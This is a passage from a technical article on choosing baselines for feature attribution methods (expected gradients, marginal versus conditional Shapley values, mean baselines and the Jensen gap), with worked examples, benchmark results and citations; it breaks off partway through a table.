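Averaging can also spread credit to the background. In the earlier product x₁ × x₂ at the input (1, 1), suppose x₁ represents the presence of a bird and x₂ represents daylight. The bird gets all the credit relative to a daylight scene without a bird (0, 1), but only half relative to a dark scene without one (0, 0). Averaging over the two baselines gives the bird 0.75 and daylight 0.25. This is reasonable for explaining how the photograph differs from a random one, but distracting for someone who only wants to know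 what makes the object a bird.

In *Local Path Integration for Attribution*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) object that expected gradients often overrates irrelevant background, and they show example maps where it does. In their measurements on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, however, expected gradients with 20 baselines beat integrated gradients with a black baseline for both networks, whether they removed pixels or inserted them. For the network VGG-16, the insertion score rose from 0.425 to 0.443 and the deletion score, where lower is better, fell from 0.222 to 0.180. Their alternative, which draws baselines from training images with similar network outputs, scored slightly better, at 0.487 for insertion and 0.175 for deletion.

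The maps alone are weak evidence for the objection, because background pixels may matter to the network. Expected gradients assigns no attribution to a feature that the network ignores everywhere. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes a network trained on handwritten digits with a corner patch whose brightness encodes the answer. Expected gradients highlights the patch, which a person might dismiss as background, and removing the patch confirms that the network relies on it.

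### Mixing different comparisons

An average over a varied population also combines comparisons that are useful for different questions. Chen and colleagues explained a network's estimate of a 74-year-old man's risk of dying within fifteen years. When they compared him with 1,000 random people, his age and sex dominated the explanation, because many of the others were younger or female. When they compared him only with older men, his sex had no effect, his age mattered less and his physical activity mattered much more. The broad average is valid, but a doctor may want to know how the man's risk differs from that of other older men.

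Sometimes the question specifies a single baseline. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) considers analysts who want to know why a forecast changed between two runs. If they average over many plausible versions of the first run, the attributions add up to the difference between the new forecast and an average forecast instead of the change they observed.

In other cases, the question calls for a comparison with a whole group. In *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients*, Bardhan, Neeraj and colleagues (2024) studied a network that searches simulated particle collisions for a hypothetical heavy quark. It has to distinguish collisions that produce the quark, called signal events, from ten kinds of ordinary background events. Physicists want to know what sets the signal apart from the background, so background events are natural baselines.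 An input of all zeros makes little sense here because some features can't be zero, and for others, such as an angle, zero is a specific measurement.

Bardhan and colleagues used 200 background events as baselines, about 20 from each process. They computed integrated gradients from each baseline for 5,000 signal events and then averaged the attributions. They call the result an "averaged baseline", although they did not average the baseline events themselves. They weighted the processes equally in one version and according to how often each occurs in real collisions in another.

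To compare the rankings, they retrained the network on only the highest-ranked features. With up to about 15 features, both averaged versions produced more accurate networks than the zero baseline. Accuracy leveled off at around 12 features, and the version weighted by frequency did slightly better than the one with equal weights.

Retraining shows which features are useful to a new network, but the original network may have used others. Averaging also may not correct every misleading ranking. The masses of certain particle jets do little to separate signal from background, yet they ranked among the top five features with both the zero baseline and the equally weighted average. They ranked much lower with the frequency-weighted average.

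### Gaussian baselines and SmoothGrad

The reference distribution can also be random noise. With Gaussian noise ε centered on the input, as in the single-draw version described earlier, the point at position α is x + (1 − α)ε, and expected gradients becomes

EGᵢ(x) = 𝔼[−εᵢ × ∂f(x + (1 − α)ε)/∂xᵢ]

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* points out the resemblance to SmoothGrad, a method for producing cleaner attribution maps. (The article's version of the formula lacks the minus sign, but its maps show absolute values, so they look the same either way.) SmoothGrad adds noise to the input, computes the gradient, and averages over many repetitions. One variant also multiplies each gradient by the noisy input:

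SGᵢ(x) = 𝔼[(xᵢ + εᵢ) × ∂f(x + ε)/∂xᵢ]

SmoothGrad computes every gradient at the noisy input, while expected gradients computes them at points along the line from the noisy input back to the original input. SmoothGrad also multiplies the gradients by the noisy input, while expected gradients multiplies them by only the noise.

These similar formulas can give very different results. In a linear model, the slopes are constant and the noise averages to zero, so expected gradients with input-centered noise gives every feature a score of zero. Only changes in slope around the input produce a nonzero score. For the two-feature model at (3, 1), with noise of standard deviation 1, expected gradients gives x₁ a score of −1 and x₂ a score of 0. These scores satisfy completeness, since the average output over the noisy copies is 6 and 5 − 6 = −1. SmoothGrad gives 14 and 1. The noise images that Kavak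 and Wachinger used avoid this cancellation because they are centered on medium gray, so xᵢ − x′ᵢ averages to the pixel's distance from gray.

### How many baselines are enough

The sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of baselines, so halving the error takes four times as many baselines. *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) gives a rule of thumb of 100 random samples for a relative error of 10 percent and 10,000 for 1 percent. The errors in the two-feature model are close to these figures. The table gives the typical error in x₁'s attribution, whose exact value is 2.

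| Number of baselines | Error with the full line for each baseline | Error with one random position for each baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.45 | 7.21 |
| 16 | 0.61 | 1.80 |
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Integrating along the full line is more accurate for a given number of baselines but takes many gradient evaluations per baseline. For a fixed number of gradient evaluations, using more baselines is usually better. In this model, 1,000 evaluations give a typical error of 0.23 if each uses a new baseline, but about 0.80 if they cover 10 baselines with 100 random positions each. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) likewise notes that expected gradients performs well with one position per baseline.

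Completeness is a poor test of whether there are enough baselines. If the integration along each line is accurate, the attributions sum to f(x) minus the average output over the sampled baselines, even if the sample contains only one. A better check is to repeat the calculation with a fresh sample and see how much the attributions change.

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, measured how the number of baselines affects the variance of attributions for a network that predicts deaths in intensive care. They ran DeepSHAP with samples of 100 to 1,000 patients as baselines, 100 times at each sample size. Increasing the baselines from 100 to 1,000 cut the variance of the attributions for age from 153 to 11, and for systolic blood pressure from 271 to 24. Both drops are slightly larger than the tenfold drop that theory predicts.

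Rankings of the 21 medical variables were less stable than these figures might suggest. Yuan and colleagues split each ranking into four groups, from most to least important, and compared the rankings from different samples. Agreement about which variables belonged in each group was 0.87 with 100 baselines and 0.92 with 1,000, where 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement about the order within groups was lower, rising from 0.43 to 0.64. Ranks varied less for the most and least important variables than for those in the middle.

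The SHAP documentation suggests 100 baselines, but Yuan and colleagues recommend using as many as the available compute allows. Their evidence comes from one dataset and one small network, so the exact numbers may not hold for others. Still, a sample of 100 may be enough to identify the main features but too small to rank features of similar importance. Many studies use fewer. For example, *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025), a paper on medical data, uses 50 training samples for expected gradients.

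Choosing the sample more carefully can reduce the number of baselines needed. Baniecki and colleagues used an algorithm that picks a small set of examples whose distribution closely matches that of the full dataset. Compared with random samples of the same size, these sets cut the error of expected gradients by 21 to 40 percent on three image datasets. Random sampling needed two to three times as many baselines to reach the same accuracy.

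## Drawing missing features from marginal or conditional distributions

Marginal sampling fills in missing features from other rows of the data, so it can create impossible inputs. If the known feature in a medical record is an age of four, the sampled ones may include a height of 180 centimeters. Conditional sampling draws only values that fit the known features, so it would fill in the height of a typical four-year-old. However, it can give credit to features that the model never uses. Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about which problem is worse.

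### Two value functions

Let x be the input to explain, X a random example from the data, and S the set of known features. Write xₛ for the known values and X₋ₛ for the missing ones. The marginal value function averages the model's output over missing values from the whole dataset:

v(S) = 𝔼[f(xₛ, X₋ₛ)]

The conditional value function averages only over examples that agree with the input on the known features:

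v(S) = 𝔼[f(xₛ, X₋ₛ) | Xₛ = xₛ]

The marginal and conditional functions both equal the model's average output when no features are known and f(x) when all are known. Their attributions therefore have the same sum but can divide it differently among the features. If the features are independent, the two functions are identical, because knowing some features doesn't change the distribution of the others. Papers also call the marginal version "interventional" or "off-manifold" and the conditional version "observational" or "on-manifold".

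Marginal sampling breaks only the link between known and missing features if all the missing values come from the same row. Shuffling every feature separately is a different method because it also breaks the links among the missing features. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of the product x₁ × x₂, where the features are either both 0 or both 1, with equal probability. The average output is 0.5 over real rows but 0.25 over shuffled ones, so the attributions at the input (1, 1) sum to 0.5 with real rows and 0.75 with shuffled ones.

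### A feature that gets credit without being used

Take the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₂², which ignores x₁. Suppose both features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.8, and the input is (2, 1). The output is 1, which equals the average output, so the attributions must sum to 0.

If only x₁ = 2 is known, marginal sampling draws x₂ from its usual distribution, and the average of x₂² is 1. Conditional sampling takes the correlation into account. Among examples with x₁ = 2, x₂ has a mean of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and a variance of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so the average of x₂² is 1.6² + 0.36 = 2.92. (Running the model once at the conditional mean, 1.6, would give 2.56 instead, a separate error that affects conditional-mean baselines.)

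| Known features | Marginal value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ = 2 | 1 | 2.92 |
| x₂ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The marginal value never changes, so both marginal Shapley values are 0. For the conditional values, the order matters:

1. If x₁ comes first, it raises the value from 1 to 2.92, a contribution of 1.92. Then x₂ lowers it back to 1, a contribution of −1.92.
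2. If x₂ comes first, the value stays at 1, and x₁ then changes nothing. Both contributions are 0.
3. Averaging over the two orders gives x₁ an attribution of 0.96 and x₂ an attribution of −0.96.

These numbers reasonably describe what an observer learns. Someone who knows that x₁ is 2 expects a large x₂ and therefore a high output, and then finds out that x₂ is only 1. But the numbers are misleading as a description of the model's calculation, because changing x₁ would never change the output. The attribution to x₁ is 1.5ρ², where ρ is the correlation between x₁ and x₂, so it is only 0.135 when ρ is 0.3.

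### The objection to crediting unused features

The dispute began because Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional value function, but their software approximated it by marginal sampling, on the simplifying assumption that features are independent. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue that these attempts were a mistake, because the marginal value function was the right one from the start.

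Their argument separates a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the model. A person's age and income may influence each other or share a cause, but changing the number entered for age does not change the number entered for income. To measure an input's effect on the output, one should therefore use marginal sampling, which sets that input and lets the others vary as they usually do, regardless of the value chosen. This requires no knowledge of how the features cause one another, because the method measures only how the model's inputs affect its output.

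Janzing and colleagues give a simpler example, in which two features are always equal, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model returns x₁. At the input (1, 1), conditional Shapley values split the credit evenly, 0.25 for each feature, although the model never reads x₂. In Shapley's theory, a player who adds nothing gets no credit. This rule still holds for the value function, because knowing x₂ changes the expected output, but it doesn't hold for the model.

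Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem on real data. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients to predict how far the disease would progress in a year. The model used only three of the ten features: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. Conditional Shapley values gave credit to the other seven as well. They point out that in a fairness audit, a nonzero attribution to a forbidden feature could convince the auditor that the model used the feature when it did not.

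Conditional attributions can also move in the wrong direction. In another of their examples, the model is 100x + y, and the data contain three equally common cases, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Raising y from 0 to 1 while x stays at 1 raises the output from 100 to 101, but y's attribution falls from about 16 to about −8. This happens because y = 0 occurs only with x = 1 in this data, so knowing that y is 0 raises the expected output.

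### The objection to impossible inputs

The argument against marginal sampling is that it tests models on inputs they were not designed to handle. In the two-feature example, about 16 percent of marginal draws have x₂ below −1, but fewer than one in 100,000 real cases with x₁ = 2 would. These unrealistic combinations do no harm in the example because the model ignores x₁, but a neural network can behave unpredictably on combinations that never appeared in its training data.

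Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, warn that assuming independence can produce very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. They treat the conditional average as the natural value function because it gives the lowest expected squared error when predicting the model's output from only some of the features. Their warning depends on this view of what an explanation should measure. A defender of marginal sampling would see nothing wrong with the marginal Shapley values for a linear model, which are exactly each feature's weight times the feature's difference from its average.

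An experiment with outliers in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) provides stronger evidence. The dataset had 10,000 points with 20 features each. In 99 percent of the points, all 20 features were noisy readings of the same hidden bit. In the rest, the first five features were readings of the opposite bit, which made those points outliers. An outlier detector classified every point correctly. A correct explanation of an outlier should give the five highest attributions to those first five features.

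Marginal Shapley values failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when the noise was low and for two-thirds when it was highest. Conditional values failed far less often. The marginal values failed because mixing features from points with different hidden bits creates new outliers, so the detector flagged an outlier even when the known features were all normal.

Frye and colleagues also show how to hide a model's reliance on a sensitive feature. If a person's sex follows from the other features, one can replace the sex input with a calculation based on those features. The new model gives the same output for every real person, but its marginal attribution for sex is exactly zero. They tried an approximate version on US census data, using a network that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They trained the network further, with a penalty for any change in output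 when the sex entry was flipped. The resulting network agreed with the original on 98.5 percent of the data. The marginal value for sex, averaged over the data, fell to zero, while the conditional values stayed similar.

Both results are correct, but they measure different things, and an auditor might need both. The second network ignores the entry for sex, so its marginal value is rightly zero, but this does not mean that the network treats men and women alike. The conditional values show that the network's predictions still track sex, but not whether it reads the entry or infers the same information from other features.

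### Explaining the model or the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between marginal and conditional distributions depends on the purpose. They call marginal values "true to the model" because they give credit only to features that the model uses, and conditional values "true to the data" because they share credit among features that carry the same information.

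Their example is the linear model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, where each feature has an average of 0 and the input is (1, 1, 1). The marginal attributions are 1, 2 and 3, whatever the correlations. If x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of 0.8 and x₁ is independent of both, the conditional attributions are 1, 2.4 and 2.6. As the correlation approaches 1, the conditional attributions of x₂ and x₃ both approach 2.5.

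Conditional attributions also depend on which features the analyst includes in the explanation. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the explanation but not to the model, body mass index received credit and the other features looked less important.

They tested both approaches on two practical tasks. One used a model that predicts whether a borrower will default on a loan. For each applicant, they ranked the features by their attributions and then set the top ones, up to ten, to their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This was nearly inevitable because the marginal attribution in a linear model is exactly the change in the model's score from setting a feature to its average. Still, measuring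 that change is right for an applicant who wants to know which entries on the form led to the rejection.

The other task was to find genes that affect the response to a drug. The researchers took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukemia patients, picked 40 genes at random, and simulated a response that depended only on those 40. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal values did, because they gave some credit to genes that the model had left out. Marginal values alone shared credit in a similar way when the researchers used an Elastic Net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes.

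Frye and colleagues also checked the "true to the data" interpretation by training a model to predict LSD use from whether people had used ten other drugs, then training a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten. The conditional values, averaged over the data, closely matched the average gain in accuracy from adding each feature and retraining. Conditional values are therefore a reasonable guide to which features are worth measuring, at least when the model is accurate. Chen and colleagues prefer marginal values for explaining what a particular model does, which they consider the goal of most explainable AI.

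### Attempts at a middle way

Some methods are designed to avoid impossible inputs without full conditional sampling. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) bases the choice of distribution on how the features influence one another. Its value function draws the missing features from the distribution they would have if the known features were forced to take their values. If a hidden common cause explains the correlation between two features, forcing one doesn't change the other, so the result matches marginal sampling. If each feature influences the other, the result matches conditional sampling.

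In the example with f = x₂², the unused x₁ would receive an attribution of 0.96 if x₁ causes x₂, since forcing x₁ to 2 would raise x₂. It would receive 0 if x₂ causes x₁. These attributions are sensible as a description of the world, but computing them requires a causal diagram that analysts often don't have.

Other methods limit marginal sampling to plausible inputs. ManifoldShap (2023) allows only mixtures that lie on an estimated data manifold. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) instead uses exact rules from the database. In its example, a loan model receives an applicant's age and life stage, and each age belongs to exactly one life stage. Ordinary marginal sampling can combine an age of 35 with the life stage "older". RelShap finds the rule in the database or the data and fills in "middle". For one rejected applicant, this reduced the attribution of life stage from 0.23,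 the highest of any feature, to 0.

To test the methods against a known answer, Lee and colleagues built a model whose output depends only on age for valid inputs. For impossible combinations of age and life stage, the model adds an arbitrary amount. They counted how often each method used an impossible combination.

| Method | Share of feature subsets with impossible inputs |
|---|---|
| Marginal sampling (Kernel SHAP) | 31.8% |
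| ManifoldShap | 5.1% |
| Estimated conditional sampling | 4.8% |
| RelShap | 0% |

Only RelShap ranked age above life stage for every applicant. Kernel SHAP, a common algorithm that estimates Shapley values from a sample of feature subsets, did worse as the arbitrary amount grew. The model was designed to expose the mistake that RelShap prevents, so the test shows that the mistake can matter but doesn't measure how much it matters for ordinary models. The mistake was common across the nine datasets in the study, where standard estimators broke at least one database rule for roughly two-thirds or more of the feature subsets.

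RelShap has no effect on correlations that are strong but not exact. In the two-feature example, no rule excludes x₁ = 2 and x₂ = −1, so RelShap would leave the marginal draws unchanged. The restriction also brings back some of the problem that critics see in conditional sampling. If the life stage is "older", only older ages are valid, so life stage can receive some credit even when the model uses only age. A false rule would distort every explanation, and such rules are easy to find by accident in a small dataset.

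### Estimating conditional distributions

Marginal sampling needs only a list of examples. Conditional sampling needs the distribution of the missing features for every possible set of known ones.

Drawing missing features from real examples that share the known values rarely works when features are continuous. If no other patient has exactly the same blood pressure, the only match is the patient being explained. Sundararajan and Najmi show that when every value is unique, the first feature in any order receives all the credit, so averaging over orders gives every feature the same attribution. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data was enough to cause this.

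Nearest-neighbor methods accept examples that are close to the known values, or give them more weight. How close they must be is a matter of judgment, and Sundararajan and Najmi found that tolerances of 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations gave different attributions.

If the features follow a multivariate normal distribution, a formula gives the answer directly. Let μ be the means and Σ the covariances, with k for the known features and m for the missing ones. The missing features are then also normal, with

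mean = μₘ + Σₘₖ Σₖₖ⁻¹ (xₖ − μₖ)

covariance = Σₘₘ − Σₘₖ Σₖₖ⁻¹ Σₖₘ

For the two-feature example, these formulas give the mean of 1.6 and variance of 0.36 used above. They are fast to compute, but they assume that the features are jointly normal, and real data are often skewed or contain categories. Copula methods relax this assumption by first transforming each feature to follow a normal distribution.

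Generative models can learn more complicated distributions. A variational autoencoder has an encoder that compresses an example into a short code and a decoder that turns codes back into examples. Frye and colleagues add a second encoder that takes only the known features as input and learns to predict which codes the full example might have. To fill in missing features, they draw a code from this prediction and decode it. A flow model instead learns to gradually transform random noise into realistic values.

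One can also estimate the conditional value without drawing samples. It is the best prediction of the model's output from the known features, so one can train a regression model to make that prediction. Frye and colleagues compared this approach with their autoencoder by measuring the squared difference between the estimate from a subset of features and the model's output with all features known.

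| Data | Marginal draws | Variational autoencoder | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 |
| Abalone (shellfish) | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 |
| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 |

No method can score zero, because a subset of the features can't fully determine the output. For the drug data, the best possible score was 0.0436, which regression almost reached. Regression also needed about a tenth as many runs of the explained model. But each new model needs a new regression, whereas an autoencoder trained once on the data works for any model. The test measures how well each method estimates the conditional value, so the poor scores for marginal draws don't count against marginal sampling as a way to explain a model.

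### Tabular foundation models

Training a separate regression for each subset of features tends to be the most accurate approach, but training thousands of neural networks takes too long. In *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, Olsen and Christensen (2026) instead use TabPFN, a network already trained on more than 100 million artificial tables that can make predictions from a new table of examples without further training. For each subset, they give TabPFN the known features and the explained model's outputs, and it predicts the output for the case being explained.

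The researchers first tested it on simulated data with eight normally distributed features, for which they could calculate the correct Shapley values. TabPFN was the most accurate of the regression methods. Methods that assumed a normal or nearly normal distribution were even more accurate, but they had the advantage that the data fit their assumption. When the researchers switched to a heavy-tailed distribution, those methods became notably less accurate.

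They used the same error measure as Frye and colleagues on five real datasets. TabPFN had the lowest error on three of them: the diabetes data and two versions of the abalone data. On the abalone data with all eight features, it beat the previous best method, a variational autoencoder, by 3.3 percent and took about 4 minutes instead of 12 hours. The time comparison somewhat favors TabPFN because it ran on a graphics processor and the older methods did not.

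TabPFN did worse when the explained model's output changed in jumps, as it does for models built from decision trees. On the wine data, its error ranged from 0.129 to 0.145 across versions, compared with 0.071 for separately trained random forests. Marginal sampling had an error of 0.145, so TabPFN had captured little of the information the known features gave about the output. Olsen and Christensen recommend choosing a regression method that resembles the model being explained. On census data with 14 features, TabPFN was nearly as accurate as the tree-based methods and took three days instead of 35.

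TabPFN accepts tables with missing entries, so the researchers also tried the shortcut of giving it the complete data once and leaving the unknown features blank in each query. The errors were several times larger on the abalone data, probably because TabPFN's training tables rarely had whole columns missing. Showing it examples with the same features left blank helped a great deal, but separate predictions for each subset were usually still better.

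### MotionBench-XAI

In another benchmark, *MotionBench-XAI*, Papillon, Cornelis and Miolane (2026) compare several ways of filling in missing features in time-series data. They generated five artificial datasets of moving points, some with the correlations of a human skeleton and some with a repeating rhythm like walking. They trained up to three kinds of network on each to sort sequences into three classes. Because they had designed the distributions, they could calculate correct marginal and conditional attributions for every network.

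The features were time windows, joints, or single joints within single time windows. The main score is 1 minus the correlation between estimated and correct attributions, so 0 is perfect. Each method is scored against the correct attributions for its own family, marginal or conditional. The table shows the results for time windows.

| Way of filling in | Weakly correlated | Heavy-tailed | Skeleton | Rhythmic skeleton |
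|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal draws | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Draws from similar sequences | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Gaussian formula | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.87 |
| Flow model | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| Draws from the true conditional distribution | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

The autoencoder appears to win easily on the first three datasets, even against draws from the true distribution. That should not be possible if the score measured only how well a method models the data. Papillon and colleagues averaged five draws and ran the network once on the result, while the correct answers use the exact mean, the average of infinitely many draws. An autoencoder whose draws vary too little can therefore get closer to that mean than the average of five draws from the true distribution does.

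The same noise explains the marginal results. All the features in these datasets have a mean of zero, so filling in zeros gives the exact marginal answer. The 0.36 for marginal draws on the weakly correlated data comes entirely from using only five random draws. The table is a fair guide to which method works best with few draws under this procedure, but it doesn't show that conditional attributions are better than marginal ones.

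Comparing the zero fill with the correct conditional attributions gives a cleaner measure of how far marginal and conditional attributions differ. The zero fill's score is 0.25 for time windows on the weakly correlated data and 0.72 for the finest division of the rhythmic skeleton data. Earlier benchmarks that compared every method with the conditional attributions would have counted this difference as an error, even though the zero fill gives the marginal attributions exactly.

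The conditional methods failed on rhythmic motion for a different reason. When the movement repeats, each time window contains most of the information in the others, so the correct conditional attributions are nearly equal and small errors change their ranking. With joints instead of time windows as the features, the autoencoder's score on the rhythmic skeleton improved from 0.87 to 0.22. When the researchers divided the data more finely, into single joints within single windows, the autoencoder was no better than marginal draws on the ordinary skeleton and heavy-tailed data.

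Papillon and colleagues then applied the methods to recordings of people with Parkinson's disease walking, to electrocardiograms and to everyday sounds, where nobody knows the correct attributions. For time windows in the walking data, two standard tests gave different winners. Marginal draws scored highest on a test of whether the attributions match the drop in the network's output when features are hidden, while filling in the average scored highest on a test that removes the most important windows first. Each method also filled in the hidden features in its own way during the tests, so the methods weren't tested under identical conditions. The researchers recommend using a generative model only after checking that it can reconstruct hidden features well, and using marginal sampling otherwise.

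## Mean and conditional-mean baselines in nonlinear models

Conditional and marginal sampling both run the model on many filled-in inputs and average the outputs. Averaging the inputs first and running the model once takes less computation. The usual version averages each feature over the training data and uses the result as a single baseline. Sarpong and Commey list this population mean among the common references. It takes no more computation than a black image, and it reflects the data. But a nonlinear model's output at the average input is generally not its average output, so attributions based on the average input can be wrong in size, in sign, or in how they divide credit among the features.

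Three operations are easy to confuse:

1. Averaging attributions: compute attributions for each baseline separately, then average them, as expected gradients does.
2. Averaging baselines: compute the average input, then compute attributions once with that input as the baseline. This is the mean baseline.
3. Filling in conditional means: for each set S of known features, replace the missing features with their average among cases that share the known values, then run the model once on the result. This is the conditional-mean baseline, and its filler values change with S.

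The third operation is a shortcut for conditional sampling, whose value function is 𝔼[f(xₛ, X₋ₛ) | Xₛ = xₛ]. The shortcut averages X₋ₛ before applying the model, which gives f(xₛ, 𝔼[X₋ₛ | Xₛ = xₛ]).

### When the shortcuts are exact

For a linear model, f(x) = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ, the first two operations give identical attributions:

1. The slope for feature i is wᵢ everywhere, so its attribution relative to a baseline x′ is wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ).
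2. The average of this attribution over baselines is wᵢ(xᵢ − 𝔼[x′ᵢ]).
3. This is also the attribution relative to the single baseline 𝔼[x′].

Step 1 fails for a nonlinear model because the average slope along the line depends on where the line starts. In the earlier model f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − 1)² + x₂ at the input (3, 1), the average slope in x₁ is b + 1 when the baseline has x₁ = b. This is why x₁ received an attribution of 3 with the average input as the baseline, but 2 from averaging the attributions.

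The third operation matches conditional sampling if the model is affine in the missing features, which means that they enter only through a constant plus a weighted sum:

1. Write the model as f(xₛ, x₋ₛ) = a(xₛ) + c(xₛ) · x₋ₛ. The constant a and the weights c may depend on the known features in any way.
2. With the known features fixed, a and c are fixed too, so the conditional average of the output is a(xₛ) + c(xₛ) · 𝔼[X₋ₛ | Xₛ = xₛ].
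3. This is the model's output at the conditional mean.

Step 1 fails if the missing features are squared or multiplied by each other. For the product x₁ × x₂, the shortcut is exact when one feature is known, because the product is then affine in the other, but it isn't exact when both are missing. In the earlier example, where the features are either both 0 or both 1, the average product is 0.5, but the product of the averages is 0.25. Shapley values use every subset of features, including the empty one, so the shortcut is guaranteed to be exact for every subset only if the model is affine in all its features together, which makes it linear.

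Even for a linear model, the third operation can differ from the first two. If knowing one feature changes the expected value of another, that other feature's conditional mean will differ from its ordinary mean. Marginal and conditional sampling disagree for the same reason.

### The Jensen gap

With the average input (0, 0) as the baseline, the attributions for f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − 1)² + x₂ at (3, 1) are 3 and 1, which sum to 4. The model's average prediction is 2. Someone who assumes the attributions add up to the difference between this prediction and the average would expect an output of 2 + 4 = 6, but the model's output is 5.

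The error of 1 is the Jensen gap, the average prediction minus the prediction at the average input: 𝔼[f(X)] − f(𝔼[X]) = 2 − 1. It is named after Jensen's inequality, by which the gap is never negative for a function that curves upward and never positive for one that curves downward.

| | x₁ | x₂ | Sum | Sum plus output at the average input (1) | Sum plus average output (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
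| Mean baseline | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Averaged attributions | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The attributions still satisfy completeness. They sum to f(x) − f(𝔼[X]), as they must for any single baseline, and adding them to f(𝔼[X]) = 1 gives the correct output of 5. But they do not sum to f(x) − 𝔼[f(X)], so a standard completeness check passes even if someone mistakenly describes f(𝔼[X]) as "the average prediction".

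Hentschel (2026), in *Canonical Integrated Gradients*, works through the same model and separates two kinds of error. A mean baseline can explain a gap of the wrong size. Averaging attributions over the data explains the right gap, but how to divide that gap is still debatable and depends on the reference set. Hentschel also accepts that the mean baseline can be used to answer a different question: how a prediction differs from the prediction at the average input.

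The error in the total is the same for every input because it depends only on the baselines. In a simulation of one million inputs, Hentschel found that the attribution of x₁ averaged 1.00 with the mean baseline and 0.00 with averaged attributions. Effects measured relative to the average prediction should cancel across the whole population, but with the mean baseline, x₁ seems to raise the output of the typical case above average.

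An error of this size can reverse the conclusion for an individual input. The mean baseline gives x₁ an attribution of (x₁ − 1)² − 1, while averaging gives (x₁ − 1)² − 2. The first is positive and the second negative when (x₁ − 1)² is between 1 and 2, which happens for about 18 percent of inputs drawn from the data distribution. At x₁ = −0.2, for example, the attributions are 0.44 and −0.56.

The mean baseline and averaged attributions may still rank features the same way over the whole dataset. In the same simulation, the average absolute attribution of x₁ was 1.64 with the mean baseline and 1.78 with averaged attributions, while that of x₂ was 0.80 with both. By either method, x₁ matters about twice as much as x₂.

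### How large the gap is

A Taylor expansion around the average input μ estimates the gap. Let H be the Hessian of the model at μ, the matrix of its second derivatives, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the features.

1. Near μ, f(X) ≈ f(μ) + ∇f(μ) · (X − μ) + ½ (X − μ)ᵀ H (X − μ).
2. The average of X − μ is zero, so the middle term disappears on average.
3. The last term averages to half the sum of Hᵢⱼ Σᵢⱼ over all pairs of features, which equals half the trace of HΣ (the sum of its diagonal entries).

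So 𝔼[f(X)] − f(μ) ≈ ½ tr(HΣ). The gap can be large only if f curves in a direction in which the data vary. In the two-feature model, the only nonzero second derivative is the one with respect to x₁, which is 2. The variance of x₁ is 1, so the formula gives ½ × 2 × 1 = 1, which is exact because the model is quadratic. For the product x₁ × x₂, the formula gives the covariance of the two features, which is 0.25 in the earlier example and is also exact.

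The second-order formula is less accurate for the curves that classifiers use. Suppose a medical model outputs a probability of disease, p, and the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), are normally distributed across patients with mean −4 and standard deviation 2. The risk at the average log-odds is 1.8 percent, but the average risk is 6.8 percent because a minority of high-risk patients raises the average. The gap is 5.0 percentage points, but the formula gives 3.4.

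On the log-odds scale, the same model could be linear in its features and have no gap. Whether a mean baseline is safe therefore depends on which output the attributions explain. Software can also mix the scales. SHAP's KernelExplainer documentation describes an option that averages outputs as probabilities but reports explanations in log-odds. With that option, the explanations in this example would start from −2.6, the log-odds of 6.8 percent, rather than from −4.

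For networks built from ReLU units, the formula can predict no gap when there is one. These networks are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. For example, let x be normal with mean 2 and standard deviation 1 in the saturating function from earlier, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output at the mean is 1 and the Hessian there is 0, so the predicted gap is 0. But inputs below 1 have lower outputs, which brings the average output down to 0.92. Decision trees have the same problem because their outputs change only in jumps. For these models, measuring the gap requires running the model on data.

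### Conditional means

Filling in conditional means removes part of the error but adds a new one. It seems more careful because the filled-in values depend on the known features. Suppose f(x₁, x₂) = x₂², where both features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.8, and the input to explain is (1, 1). The output is 1, which is also the average output, so there is no difference to explain.

If only x₁ = 1 is known, x₂ has a conditional mean of 0.8 and a conditional variance of 0.36. Sampling x₂ and averaging the outputs gives 0.8² + 0.36 = 1, whereas running the model once at the conditional mean gives 0.8² = 0.64.

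| Known features | Sampling | Conditional mean | Mean baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
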